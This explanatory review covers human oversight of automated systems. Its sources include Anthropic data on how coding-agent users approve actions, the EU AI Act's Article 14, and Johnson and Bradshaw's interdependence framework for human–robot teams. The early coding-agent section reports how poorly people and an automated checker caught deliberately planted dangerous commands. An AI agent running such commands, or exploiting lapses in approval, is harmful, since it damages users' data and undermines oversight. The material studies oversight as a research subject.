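Coding agents are programs that read files, write code and run commands for a programmer. Some of the best data on their use come from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the agent Claude Code. At the time of Anthropic's first study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.

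Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions per turn to experienced users no longer checking every step and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be the selective reliance that calibration requires, and it is more hopeful than the findings from driving. But experienced users may also have longer turns, which give them more opportunities to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found an average of 5 actions per instruction for novices at a task and 12 for experts. If new and experienced users of the tool differed by the same amount, interruptions would fall with experience from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the tool, but it shows that a rising rate per turn does not prove closer supervision.

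By August 2026, Anthropic itself had doubts about approval prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. A high approval rate is not bad in itself, since most commands are harmless. How people respond to the harmful ones matters more.

The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. An automatic checker blocked the same commands 89% of the time.

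| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The checker let through 116 dangerous commands, and people refused only six (about 5%) of them. Adding a person to the checker would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was about to make the automatic checker the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were working in a test environment on code that was not theirs, and may have cared less than programmers with something to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The comparison also leaves out how often the checker and the testers blocked harmless commands. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what laboratory research on monitoring would predict.

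An independent survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Most developers said agents reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding, which is closer to the driving results than to the idea that automation makes work easy. The sample was not representative, and the developers described their own habits.

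Developers have to review a coding agent's actions as well as its code, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a developer has to judge both what a command would do and whether it fits the task, and that an approval prompt does not ensure they understand either.

### Checking work that nobody watched

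Long unattended tasks make this harder. Claude Code's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In the study of 400,000 sessions, each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, and sometimes to more than 100 actions. Reading that much output takes ten minutes at 240 words a minute, so a person who reads everything can easily take longer than the agent.

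The difficulty may come from passivity as well as volume. Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who returns after an hour knows what they asked for but has not considered the alternatives the agent rejected. Endsley and Kiris suspected that this kind of passivity caused the loss of understanding in their route-choice experiment. Programmers seem to worry about this loss too. In *Hedwig* (2026), a survey of 21 experienced users, 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

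Automated tests can replace some of the reading, but they check only what somebody thought to test. Lou and colleagues add that people often have to judge whether a result is suitable as well as correct.

These are good reasons to expect people to check work less well the longer it runs unattended, but none of these studies measured this directly. An experiment could plant the same error in a short task and a long one and compare how many people find it in each. The agent can also help by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It is not known whether it stopped at the right moments.

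### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

European law relies on people to do this kind of supervision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
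- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has done;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

High-risk uses under the Act include recruitment and credit decisions. The Act exempts military systems, leaves cars mostly to their own approval rules, and does not list ordinary coding assistants as high-risk. The evidence from drivers, pilots and programmers is therefore relevant to Article 14 only by analogy.

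The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covered. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the article may apply later than the 2024 text provides.

The evidence suggests that people can meet some of these requirements much better than others. Training can teach someone a system's general limits, but it is harder to notice when the system is failing. The Uber operator had three weeks of training and a display that showed nothing wrong.

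Being aware of over-reliance seems to protect against it only weakly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than developers who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so the knowledge need not have made anyone careless. But it did not make them careful enough to cancel out the difference.

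Being able to override a machine helps only people who can tell when it is wrong, and the results from Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people sometimes overrule a better AI by mistake. A stop button is also useful only if the system can stop safely. A car in a traffic lane cannot simply wait as a recruitment system can, and an agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable.

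People seem to engage more with questions that are worth their attention. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans and 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those users may have changed their minds about what they wanted, so the higher rate does not show that they were good at spotting bad plans. But it suggests that a few decisions about goals and methods would make better use of an overseer than hundreds of approvals.

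Article 14 is about what a system's design enables people to do, and a company could provide every listed control without learning whether anyone uses them in time. Planting known errors in an overseer's normal work, as Anthropic did with its testers, would give a company or regulator a detection rate to judge.

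## What is interdependence, and how is it said to connect the other concepts?

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw use "interdependence" to mean what a person and a machine need from each other to do their work. A company that plants errors in an overseer's work learns how many the overseer catches, but not why the rest get through. The display may hide them, the machine may do too much of the work alone, or the overseer may trust the machine too much. Researchers who study awareness, automation and trust would each suggest a different fix. Johnson and Bradshaw think designers should begin with the more basic question of how the person and the machine depend on each other.

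### Where the idea came from

In 1967 the organisation theorist James Thompson distinguished three types of interdependence, according to how the output of one part of an organisation affects another. Interdependence is pooled if each part adds to a common result without dealing directly with the others, as when three robots search separate floors. It is sequential if one part's output is the next part's input, as when a robot reports a warm shape and a rescuer then goes to the room. It is reciprocal if outputs go back and forth, as when a robot's picture changes the operator's next instruction, which changes the next picture.

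In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) consider Thompson's types of interdependence relevant to machines but too coarse to describe close work on a single task. They also point out that Thompson never defined interdependence itself.

The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley studied pairs of people in 1959. In their theory, each member of a pair has some power over what the other gets out of the relationship, and this limits how freely either can use that power. The theory does not apply neatly to a robot, which gets nothing out of a relationship. Johnson and colleagues took from it the idea that interdependence is about relationships.

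They took the purpose of those relationships from Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston, who in 1994 defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities. If no activity depends on another, there is nothing to coordinate. Designing a team only by dividing up its tasks can therefore miss the dependencies between them. James March and Herbert Simon had remarked that coordination problems vanish if one takes the problem of assigning tasks literally. For example, a plan might give the ground floor to the robot and the first floor to a rescuer, but leave open what the rescuer should do if the robot finds the only staircase blocked.

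### Dependence and interdependence

Johnson and colleagues first define the capacity of a single party, which is everything that party must itself have to do an activity competently, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. To fetch a can of soda, for example, a robot has to know where the refrigerator is, plan a path to it, open the door and recognise the right can. It also needs enough battery charge, and enough speed if somebody wants the can within 30 seconds.

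A party is independent if it has all the capacity required in the circumstances, and dependent if it lacks any of it. This definition doesn't mention a partner, so a robot with a flat battery is dependent even if nobody is there to recharge it.

Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. This differs from the dictionary meaning, mutual dependence. A goods wagon depends on an engine to move, but the engine can move without the wagon. The two are interdependent only because they share a job, such as taking freight from one town to another, for which the engine supplies the power and the wagon supplies the space.

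The dependencies can be hard or soft. The parties must deal with a hard dependency to do the work, as when a load is too heavy for one of them to carry. A soft dependency is an opportunity to do the work better, faster or more reliably together, even though one party could manage alone. People respond to soft dependencies when they say they are running late, warn someone about a step, or mention that it has started to rain. So does an operator who tells a search robot that room 12 is only a broom cupboard.

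Soft dependencies are easy for an engineer to miss, because the system works without them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that handling them well often separates great teams from good ones. They base this on experience and give no data, but it's plausible for emergencies, where a remark that nobody strictly needed may save several minutes.

Other researchers define required interdependence differently. Verhagen, in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, ranks relationships by strength, from complete independence to required interdependence, and reserves the top rank for actions that neither party can do alone but both can do together, such as carrying a table too heavy for one person. If a robot cannot open a door but its operator easily could, the relationship falls below that rank, although Johnson and colleagues would call the robot's dependency hard. A reader comparing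 studies therefore has to check which meaning of "required" each one uses.

### How a remedy creates a new dependency

A blind person who wants to walk through a town lacks the capacity to see, and a guide dog can make up for this. But the dog does not know where its owner wants to go, so the owner needs a way to steer it. This need exists only because the two are working together.

Johnson and colleagues use this example to show that dependencies cascade. Each relationship that a designer sets up to meet one need can create other needs, which call for further relationships. Suppose that a search robot's heat sensor raises too many false alarms, and its designers decide that the operator should confirm every find. Calling this remedy "human confirmation" leaves out the new needs it creates. The operator needs a picture of each warm shape, the robot needs a working radio link to send it, and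 somebody has to decide what the robot does while it waits. With several robots, the operator also has to divide attention among their requests.

### Observability, predictability and directability

To manage these relationships, the parties need ways to understand and influence each other. Johnson and colleagues sort these into three kinds of support. Each kind requires something of both parties, because a signal is useful only if someone can receive it.

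| Support | What one party provides | What the other party does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Shows its status and what it knows about the team, task and surroundings | Notices and interprets what it is shown | The robot sends its position, and the operator reads it on the map |
| Predictability | Acts in ways that others can reasonably plan around | Takes those likely actions into account | The robot announces that it is going upstairs, and the operator sends a second robot elsewhere |
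| Directability | Accepts direction or influence | Gives direction or influence | The operator asks the robot to check the stairwell, and it does |

Observability and directability apply to both the operator and the robot. The robot may have to observe the operator. Directability covers suggestions and warnings as well as commands, so a robot that warns its operator about a cracked floor is directing a person. One message can therefore provide more than one kind of support.

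In their 2021 framework, Johnson and Bradshaw explain the differences between observability, predictability and directability with an example of two friends meeting for coffee. If one friend can follow the other's position on a phone, the other is observable, but the one waiting may have to watch the screen all afternoon. Agreeing on a time makes the arrival predictable, so the waiting friend needs to look only a few minutes beforehand. After several meetings, that friend may learn that the other always comes 15 minutes late and can predict the arrival better. A phone call asking to meet at a different café adds directability. One kind of support can therefore partly replace another, but a pair that has all three can cope with more kinds of surprise.

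For simplicity, Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" to cover two properties that some roboticists separate. One is whether a robot does what people expect once they know its goal. The other, which Anca Dragan and her co-authors call legibility, is whether people can work out the goal from watching the robot move. Combining them is convenient for a checklist, but a designer may have to choose between them. If a robot is heading for one of two neighbouring doors, an operator who knows which one would expect the shortest path, while a wider curve would reveal the goal sooner to an operator who doesn't.

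The three supports were not entirely new. Johnson and colleagues find the same problems, under other names, in a 2007 field study by Kristen Stubbs and others, in which scientists worked with a distant robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, did not understand some of its decisions, and had no authority over certain actions. The supports also condense most of the ten challenges for automation that Klein, Woods and colleagues set out in 2004. For example, observability covers revealing status, interpreting signals and managing attention.

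The goal in *Coactive Design* is to give the relationships the designer has chosen enough support, but not too much. If eight robots each send a status message every five seconds, the operator gets 96 messages a minute, and the one that matters is harder to find. A system can also offer too much directability. A coding agent that asks permission for every command gives its user constant opportunities to direct it, but Anthropic found that users approved nearly all such requests. A robot can also be too predictable. If it never leaves its announced route, it will not take a short cut when one opens up.

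To judge how much support is sufficient, a designer needs some estimate of the time and attention each support takes. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly address the last of the ten challenges, controlling the cost of coordination. Their approach helps a designer find where support is needed, but the designer still has to find the right amount by testing.

### The framework as a chain

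Johnson and Bradshaw's 2021 framework explains where interdependence comes from and what follows from it:

1. **Three things shape a rough plan.** They are the team's shared goals, the requirements of the work, and the relationships between the members.
2. **The plan contains individual and joint requirements.** A member can meet an individual requirement alone, while a joint requirement involves at least two of them.
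3. **Joint requirements create interdependence** as the team carries out the plan.
4. **Observability, predictability and directability let the team manage it.**
5. **Outcomes revise the plan.** They can also change the goals, the requirements of the work and the relationships.

Suppose a robot, its operator and an incident commander want to search an office block within an hour. The work requires them to finish the ground floor before the stairs, which may collapse. Their relationships include the commander's authority to call off the search and the operator's ten hours on duty so far. They make a rough plan in which the robot searches and the operator confirms its finds. Steering around rubble is an individual requirement for the robot, but confirming a warm shape is a joint one, so the operator needs to see the shape, know when to expect a question and be able to send the robot back. If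 the first four finds are radiators, the team may start confirming finds in batches, which changes what the operator needs to see and when.

Relationships between people can require joint work even when the task does not. A supervisor might assign two people to a job that one could do, so that the less experienced person learns. A task can also change from individual to joint work. One person can normally hammer a nail alone, but the task becomes joint if someone else has to hold the nail.

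The meaning of "interdependence" shifted slightly between the 2014 and 2021 accounts. In the 2014 account, it means the relationships that manage dependencies, including both the reason for each relationship and the remedy. In the 2021 account, it means a state that the plan creates and the team then has to manage. The difference rarely matters in practice, but it can confuse anyone measuring interdependence, because a team that needs a lot of coordination and one that coordinates very well could both count as highly interdependent.

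A team can also misjudge how well it works together if it looks only at outcomes. Johnson and Bradshaw compare teamwork to insurance. A good copilot checks the pilot's flight path, but if the pilot makes no mistakes, the flight ends just as it would have with an inattentive copilot. An experiment that measures only routine performance may therefore find no benefit from teamwork. Conversely, a team can score well with little teamwork. *Who Is Helping Whom?* paired AI agents with people in the cooking game *Overcooked* and found that high-scoring teams often had consistently low interdependence between their members' actions.

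### Where the other concepts fit

The other concepts all apply within joint activity, and common ground follows from it. People working together share countless facts, and Clark's theory does not by itself specify which ones a robot should track. Johnson and colleagues propose that the relationships between the parties determine which facts are relevant. For example, if the operator confirms the robot's finds, both need to know which rooms still have unconfirmed finds, but they may not need to know this if the robot files its own reports.

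Situation awareness rests on observability and predictability. Johnson and Bradshaw match observability to perception and predictability to projection, though comprehension, the middle level of Endsley's model, has no counterpart of its own. More practically, they propose widening what counts as "the situation". An operator's information needs are usually derived from the goals of their tasks. Johnson and Bradshaw would derive them from the joint requirements, which include what each party needs to know about the other. For example, the operator's goals might require knowing the location of survivors and the state of the floors. The joint requirements would add whether the robot is waiting for an answer and whether it knows that the operator is busy.

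Designers use levels of automation to assign roles. A level determines what the machine is responsible for and, usually implicitly, what is left to the person. Adjustable autonomy reassigns these responsibilities during the work. Both therefore change the relationships that shape the plan, which can create joint requirements nobody intended. For example, if a robot starts filing its own reports, the operator may need a new way to withdraw a false one.

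Johnson and Bradshaw add that every level between the two ends of Sheridan and Verplank's scale is joint work, because somebody has to read a suggestion, approve it, veto it or learn what the machine did. They conclude that designers should first settle how the parties will depend on each other, then use that to set how much autonomy the machine gets.

Focusing on interdependence changes the explanation of the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris suspected that people lose awareness because they stop making choices. Johnson and Bradshaw think the usual cause is that the automation doesn't let people observe it, predict it or step in. If passivity is the cause, an operator who only watches should lose awareness even with an excellent display. But a good enough display and a way to intervene should prevent most of the loss, even at a high level of automation, if the cause is poor support.

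In this chain, trust is a relationship in which one party takes a risk on another. Trust affects the plan, since an operator who distrusts the heat sensor will plan to check more rooms, and the outcomes then raise or lower that trust. The three supports give the operator evidence about when the machine deserves trust. Johnson and Bradshaw hold that trust does not exist until someone takes the risk, which puts their definition closer to reliance than Mayer and colleagues' definition is.

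### An interdependence analysis from start to finish

The 2014 method puts these ideas into a table. Johnson and colleagues demonstrate it with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis on what he called collaborative control. The robot could navigate on its own but could not always tell what was in front of it. It could then ask a person "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?", and if no answer came in time, it decided for itself.

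The designer first divides the task into subtasks and lists the capacities that each one requires. The designer then lists who could perform each subtask and who could help, and gives each party a colour, whose meaning depends on whether the party is performing or helping.

| Colour | Rating of the performer | Rating of the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
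| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it, but not enough | Must help for the work to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

In the analysis below, the robot is the performer. Johnson and colleagues supply the ratings for judging the obstacle and the robot's green rating for avoiding it. The other ratings are invented to complete the example.

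| Subtask | Required capacity | Robot performs | Person helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the obstacle | Sensing the ground ahead | Green | Red |
| Judge whether the robot can cross it | Interpreting the obstacle | Yellow | Yellow |
| Drive over or around it | Steering and avoiding collisions | Green | Green |

The two yellows in the middle row show a soft dependency. The robot can judge obstacles by itself but would make fewer mistakes with help. The bottom row shows another opportunity, because the person might suggest a quicker way round. The designer doesn't have to support every opportunity, and here chooses to support only the judgement of obstacles.

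That choice leads to three requirements:

- **Observability:** The person must be able to see the obstacle, which they can do only through the robot's sensors.
- **Predictability:** The person must be able to count on the robot to ask before it proceeds, whenever it is unsure.
- **Directability:** The person's answer must change what the robot does.

Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. The robot acted on the answer. Johnson and colleagues judge this sufficient but note that other designs would have worked too. They expect that turning requirements into a working mechanism will remain more of an art than a science.

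The full method repeats the ratings with the roles reversed. If the person makes the judgement and the robot helps, a soft dependency becomes hard, because the person cannot begin without a picture from the robot. A lost radio link then stops the work, whereas it makes the judgements less reliable when the robot makes them.

Finally, the designer checks how the new mechanism affects everything else. A person answering questions about rocks has less time to look at heat images, which might turn a green rating in another row yellow. The designer then updates the table and repeats the steps.

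The colours leave out quantities that a designer will need. Suppose the robot meets 100 obstacles. It is confident about 80 of them and judges 76 of those correctly. It is unsure about the other 20 and would judge 12 of them correctly on its own. If a person judges those 20 instead and gets 18 right, the team's total rises from 88 to 94. The table would show the same two yellows whether the gain was six correct judgements or one, and it does not show whether the gain is worth 20 interruptions. Four of the six remaining mistakes are cases in which the robot was confident but wrong, so the person is never asked about them. Meeting the predictability requirement as written would not catch these mistakes, so the designer might add a requirement for the person to see a sample of the robot's confident judgements.

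In Fong's model, people make up for a robot's limitations. Johnson and colleagues extend the model so that the person and the robot can each help the other at any point in the work. A robot might notice something the person has missed, plan a route for them, or hold a door.

### Joint activity graphs

An interdependence analysis is a document for designers, and a robot cannot run it. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) introduces joint activity graphs, which describe shared work in a form that software can execute. A graph ℷ has five parts:

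ℷ = ⟨*J*, *s*, *I*, *O*, *B*⟩

*J* is the set of smaller activities that make up the main one, each with its own graph. *I* and *O* are the inputs and outputs. *B* is the set of bindings, which link one activity's output to another's input. The synthesis function *s* determines how the results of the smaller activities combine. If going to lunch consists of eating and paying, both must succeed, so *s* is "and" rather than "or".

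For a search robot, the activity "search room 14" might take a room number as its input and contain three smaller activities: enter the room, scan it for heat and check any warm shape. A binding passes the heat image from the scan to the check. The check therefore cannot start until the scan finishes, a relationship Thompson called sequential interdependence. Activities can run at the same time unless something such as a binding prevents it.

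Bindings also help determine who needs to know what. New information is relevant to an activity in progress if it matches one of the activity's inputs, or an input to an earlier activity whose results it uses. Suppose one robot is following a path it planned from a list of obstacles. If a second robot finds a new obstacle, the software can trace the connection from the list to the plan to the path and notify the first robot, without a special rule for that case. But this works only for information that the designers made an input. A robot programmed to drive to one fixed spot, with no inputs, would have no basis for reacting to the new obstacle.

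How finely designers divide an activity determines where a partner can join in. A person usually grasps an object in one movement, which others can hardly interrupt. But if designers divide a robot's grasp into finding the object, choosing an approach and closing the hand, a teammate can watch or correct each step.

The graph leaves out who is on the team and what strategy they follow. A separate program, the JAG Engine, tracks both during the work, including who is taking part in which activity. Its designers tested it in a modified game of capture the flag between teams of drones and ground units, which were immobile mines that the drones had to carry into place. The same graph worked for simulated teams of 5 to 23 machines, while games with real hardware had five or six a side. When an opponent knocked out the drone going for the flag, another drone detected that nobody was doing that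 job and took it over. Drones also steered around opponents that only a distant teammate could detect.

Reassigning work this freely can cause failures. In one case, a drone carrying a mine switched to fetching the flag and kept trying to pick it up, which it could not do while still holding the mine. The designers had to add procedures for cleaning up after an interrupted activity. An operator who takes over a robot halfway through a job faces a similar problem.

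*Interdependence design principles in practice* describes these distributed teams as at least as good as centrally controlled ones and better at coping with lost communications. However, all the players were machines. The engine is meant to present the same choices to people through a screen, but a person may not accept, reject or notice them as reliably as a drone does. The game is good evidence that software can use an explicit description of interdependence, but weaker evidence that the description suits a team that includes people.

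### Adding willingness and permission

The colour ratings show what each party can do, but not whether a person is willing to do it or a machine is allowed to. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) extends the table to cover willingness and permission. Johnson and Bradshaw had already proposed adding a rating for trust, but only for trust in the performer. The new version divides trust into three questions: can the party do the task, will they do it, and do external factors such as safety rules permit it?

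The designer answers these questions for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. An arrangement is feasible only if all three answers are yes. The table then shows which of five team configurations are possible: the person alone, the machine alone, either one with optional help from the other, or both together because the task requires it.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues illustrate interdependence with a person and a kitchen robot making fries. The robot is not allowed to hold a knife. The person does not know how to fry, is afraid of getting burnt, and refuses to peel potatoes alone.

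| Task | Person alone | Robot alone | Both together | Feasible configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | Yes | Yes | Yes | All five |
| Peel | No, unwilling | Yes | Yes | Robot alone, robot with help, or both |
| Chop | Yes | No, not allowed | No, not allowed | Person alone |
| Fry | No, unable and unwilling | Yes | No, the person is unable and unwilling | Robot alone |

The peeling row shows why willingness depends on the role as well as the person. One person may refuse to do a job alone but happily share it, and another may resent help with a light box but welcome it with a heavy one. The chopping row is useful in practice because it distinguishes a robot that can't do a job from one that isn't allowed to. A new safety rule might change whether the robot may chop, but a better gripper would not.

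The "will" question is odd to ask about a machine, but Centeio Jorge and colleagues treat both people and machines as agents that have intentions and choose between actions. A designer who doubts that robots have intentions can still use the column by asking whether the robot's program would select the action in that situation.

They evaluated the method in two rounds. In the first, four researchers in human-machine interaction worked in pairs with an earlier version and then answered questions. That version had 24 cells to fill in per task, which the researchers found overwhelming. The current version has nine, with ticks and crosses instead of colours.

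The second round was an online focus group of two firefighters and three researchers. The firefighters' department already has a remotely controlled robot, and the group had 20 minutes to analyse how a more autonomous version might search for people in a burning building that firefighters could not enter. Two coders sorted the comments by theme, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

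Four of the five participants thought the table would help with planning, and several liked the separate column for external factors. One valued being able to explain that an AI is able and willing to do something but not permitted to. The participants also complained that the table does not help choose between feasible options, that ticks and crosses are too crude, and that the table has to be filled in again when circumstances change. One participant would not use it in rapidly changing situations, which is a serious limit for firefighting.

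Participants struggled most with the definitions. On 34 occasions, they asked or argued about what the roles, questions or subtasks meant. For example, one participant considered the robot's movement a joint performance when a firefighter steers it by remote control, while another thought it sounded like human support. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest dividing the task further, into deciding where to move and physically moving. That would help, but it would also lengthen the table, whose length had overwhelmed the first group.

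Nobody in either round built a team from the table or ran a mission with such a team. Nine people's opinions can show that experts find the table useful for discussing a design. The arguments about remote control may be part of its value, since a real team would need to settle that question before a fire. Only a comparison of actual teams can show whether designs based on such an analysis work better.

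## Do teams designed around interdependence perform better?

Interdependence analysis can improve the work of people and machines only if machines that support coordination do better than machines that don't, and if designers who use the method find better support than they would have found without it. Each condition needs its own evidence, because a good engineer might build the same display without filling in the analysis table.

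Most of the evidence comes from Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues, who invented the method. They ran an experiment with a simple computer game and used the method to prepare for a robot competition, which their team won.

### A game with coloured blocks

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) questioned the common belief that making a machine more autonomous improves the team's performance. They expected extra autonomy to help at first, because the person would have less to manage, but eventually to hurt performance, because the person would lose track of what the machine was doing. They call this opacity.

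Their game, Blocks World for Teams, has nine rooms of coloured blocks. A person and a software agent each control a figure, and together they must bring blocks to a drop zone in a set order of colours. The players cannot see each other, and each sees only the blocks in their current room.

The agent never made a mistake, so overtrust could not explain a poor result. It searched efficiently, remembered everything it had seen, and reported nothing except that it had finished a task. The game had four settings, and at each step up the agent could work for longer without attention.

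| Setting | What the person could tell the agent to do | What the agent decided by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Find or deliver a particular colour | Which room to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal | Which room to search, which colour to handle, and whether to search or deliver |

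Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played once at each setting and then ranked the settings. Johnson and colleagues compared the rankings with a Friedman test, in which a statistic above 7.8 was significant. Dividing the test statistic by 72 (24 people times 3) gives Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 if the rankings show no agreement to 1 if everyone gives the same ranking.

| What participants ranked | Result | Friedman statistic | Kendall's *W* |
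|---|---|---|---|
| How demanding the agent was | Less demanding with more autonomy | 34.2 | 0.48 |
| How aware they were of its present and future actions | Less aware with more autonomy | 49.7 | 0.69 |
| Which agent they would like to play with again | Setting 3 preferred | 22.2 | 0.31 |

Burden and opacity both changed as predicted, and participants agreed more about opacity than about burden. They also gave fewer commands as autonomy increased, which supports the burden ranking. The awareness ranking has no similar support, because nobody froze the game to test what participants knew.

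### Speed and mistakes

The evidence for the prediction about performance is much weaker. As predicted, average completion times improved with autonomy up to a point and then got worse, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20).

Johnson and colleagues add that 83% of participants were not fastest at the highest setting, but luck could explain this. If the settings made no difference, each participant would have a one-in-four chance of being fastest at setting 4, so about 75% would be fastest at another setting. The difference between 75% and 83% is two people out of 24, and luck alone would produce a figure at least this high about a quarter of the time.

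Johnson and colleagues suggest that noise hid the effect. Completion times varied by about 160 seconds from game to game, while a mistake might add 30 seconds of duplicated work. If the 160 seconds is a standard deviation, an experimenter would need roughly 450 people, each playing once at each of two settings, for an 80% chance of detecting a 30-second difference. An experiment with 24 people therefore provides little evidence about speed in either direction.

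Mistakes fit the prediction better. The goal used each colour only once, so when both players held the same colour, one of them was wasting effort. This happened almost entirely at setting 4. It could hardly have happened at other settings, because setting 4 was the only one where the agent chose a colour without being told.

The agent also blocked the person from entering a room far more often at setting 4. Johnson and colleagues treat this as only an indirect sign of poor coordination, because waiting outside a door is sometimes the most efficient choice.

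People lost ten blocks, by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. Five of these losses came at setting 4, three at setting 1 and two at the settings in between. Johnson and colleagues attribute the losses at setting 1 to workload and those at setting 4 to opacity. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only ten losses in 96 games. If the setting made no difference, there would still be about an 8% chance of five or more of the ten falling at setting 4.

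The agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy rose, but teams did not finish significantly sooner. An agent can be busy fetching a block that its partner is already carrying, so its idle time is a poor measure of what it contributes.

Fifteen of the 24 participants thought that their team had performed best at setting 3, and only four chose setting 4, which had the most capable agent. The reasons given for preferring setting 3 included "automatic, but still have control" and its low burden, even though setting 4 required fewer commands. Keeping track of a silent agent may also be a burden, which a count of commands does not measure.

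### The missing condition

Johnson and colleagues deliberately gave the agent no support for coordination beyond its completion reports, and none of the four settings combined a highly autonomous agent with good coordination. The experiment can therefore show the effect of increasing autonomy without that support, but not whether adding support would solve the problem.

Research on levels of automation offers another explanation for the same results. Onnasch and colleagues advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions. The person still chose the colours at setting 3, but the agent could choose its own at setting 4. A designer could have predicted trouble at setting 4 from that advice alone, without the concept of interdependence.

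A better test would vary autonomy and support separately. Here is an invented set of average completion times.

| | Agent reports only completion | Agent also reports its plans |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 3 | 720 seconds | 710 seconds |
| Setting 4 | 740 seconds | 680 seconds |

In this example, support saves 10 seconds at setting 3 and 60 seconds at setting 4. The 50-second difference is the key figure because Johnson and colleagues' argument implies that support matters more as autonomy rises. If setting 4 stayed slower than setting 3 even with good support, the explanation based on levels would look stronger. Because the games vary so much, an 80% chance of detecting a 50-second difference would require about 320 people playing each version once, or about 80 people playing each version four times.

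The two main kinds of mistake would need different support. *Interdependence design principles in practice* distinguishes dependence on information from dependence on resources. Players who fetch the same block lack information, which the agent can easily supply by announcing its choice. A doorway is a shared resource, so information alone isn't enough. The players have to take turns or agree to search different rooms.

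A second experiment with the same game does not fill the gap. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe 12 people who played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. When a more complex order of colours made the work more interdependent, the players tried to coordinate more often. About 60% of their communication was about progress and where the blocks were, though a team could finish without sharing either. Players of the simpler versions talked mostly about block locations and who would do what, while players of the complex ones mostly gave progress updates.

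This is useful for deciding what an agent should report, and it suggests that the answer changes with the task. But the account doesn't give the autonomy settings for this experiment or compare performance with and without the messages. Johnson and colleagues infer the importance of these messages from their frequency, but people also talk about things that don't affect the result.

### A humanoid robot and a hose

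The team's best-known success came in the Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, the first phase of a DARPA contest to encourage the development of disaster robots. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each team had to operate a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, which had 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder.

The robot had to walk over mud, hills and debris, get into a car and drive it, and connect a hose to a tap and turn the tap on. Teams attempted five versions of each of the three tasks, with half an hour per attempt. DARPA delayed communications by at least half a second and rewarded teams for sending less data, to encourage autonomous solutions.

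The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), where Johnson and Bradshaw worked, came first with 52 points out of 60. These are the results for the top four teams and the last of the nine in the published ranking. A higher data score means the team sent less data.

| Team | Points | Falls | Data score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 12 | 95 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 39 | 12 | 99 |
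| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 34 | 20 | 77 |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 19 | 98 |
| Case Western University | 23 | 29 | 81 |

IHMC had decided to accept a data penalty in return for keeping the operator involved. Its data score suggests that the penalty was small.

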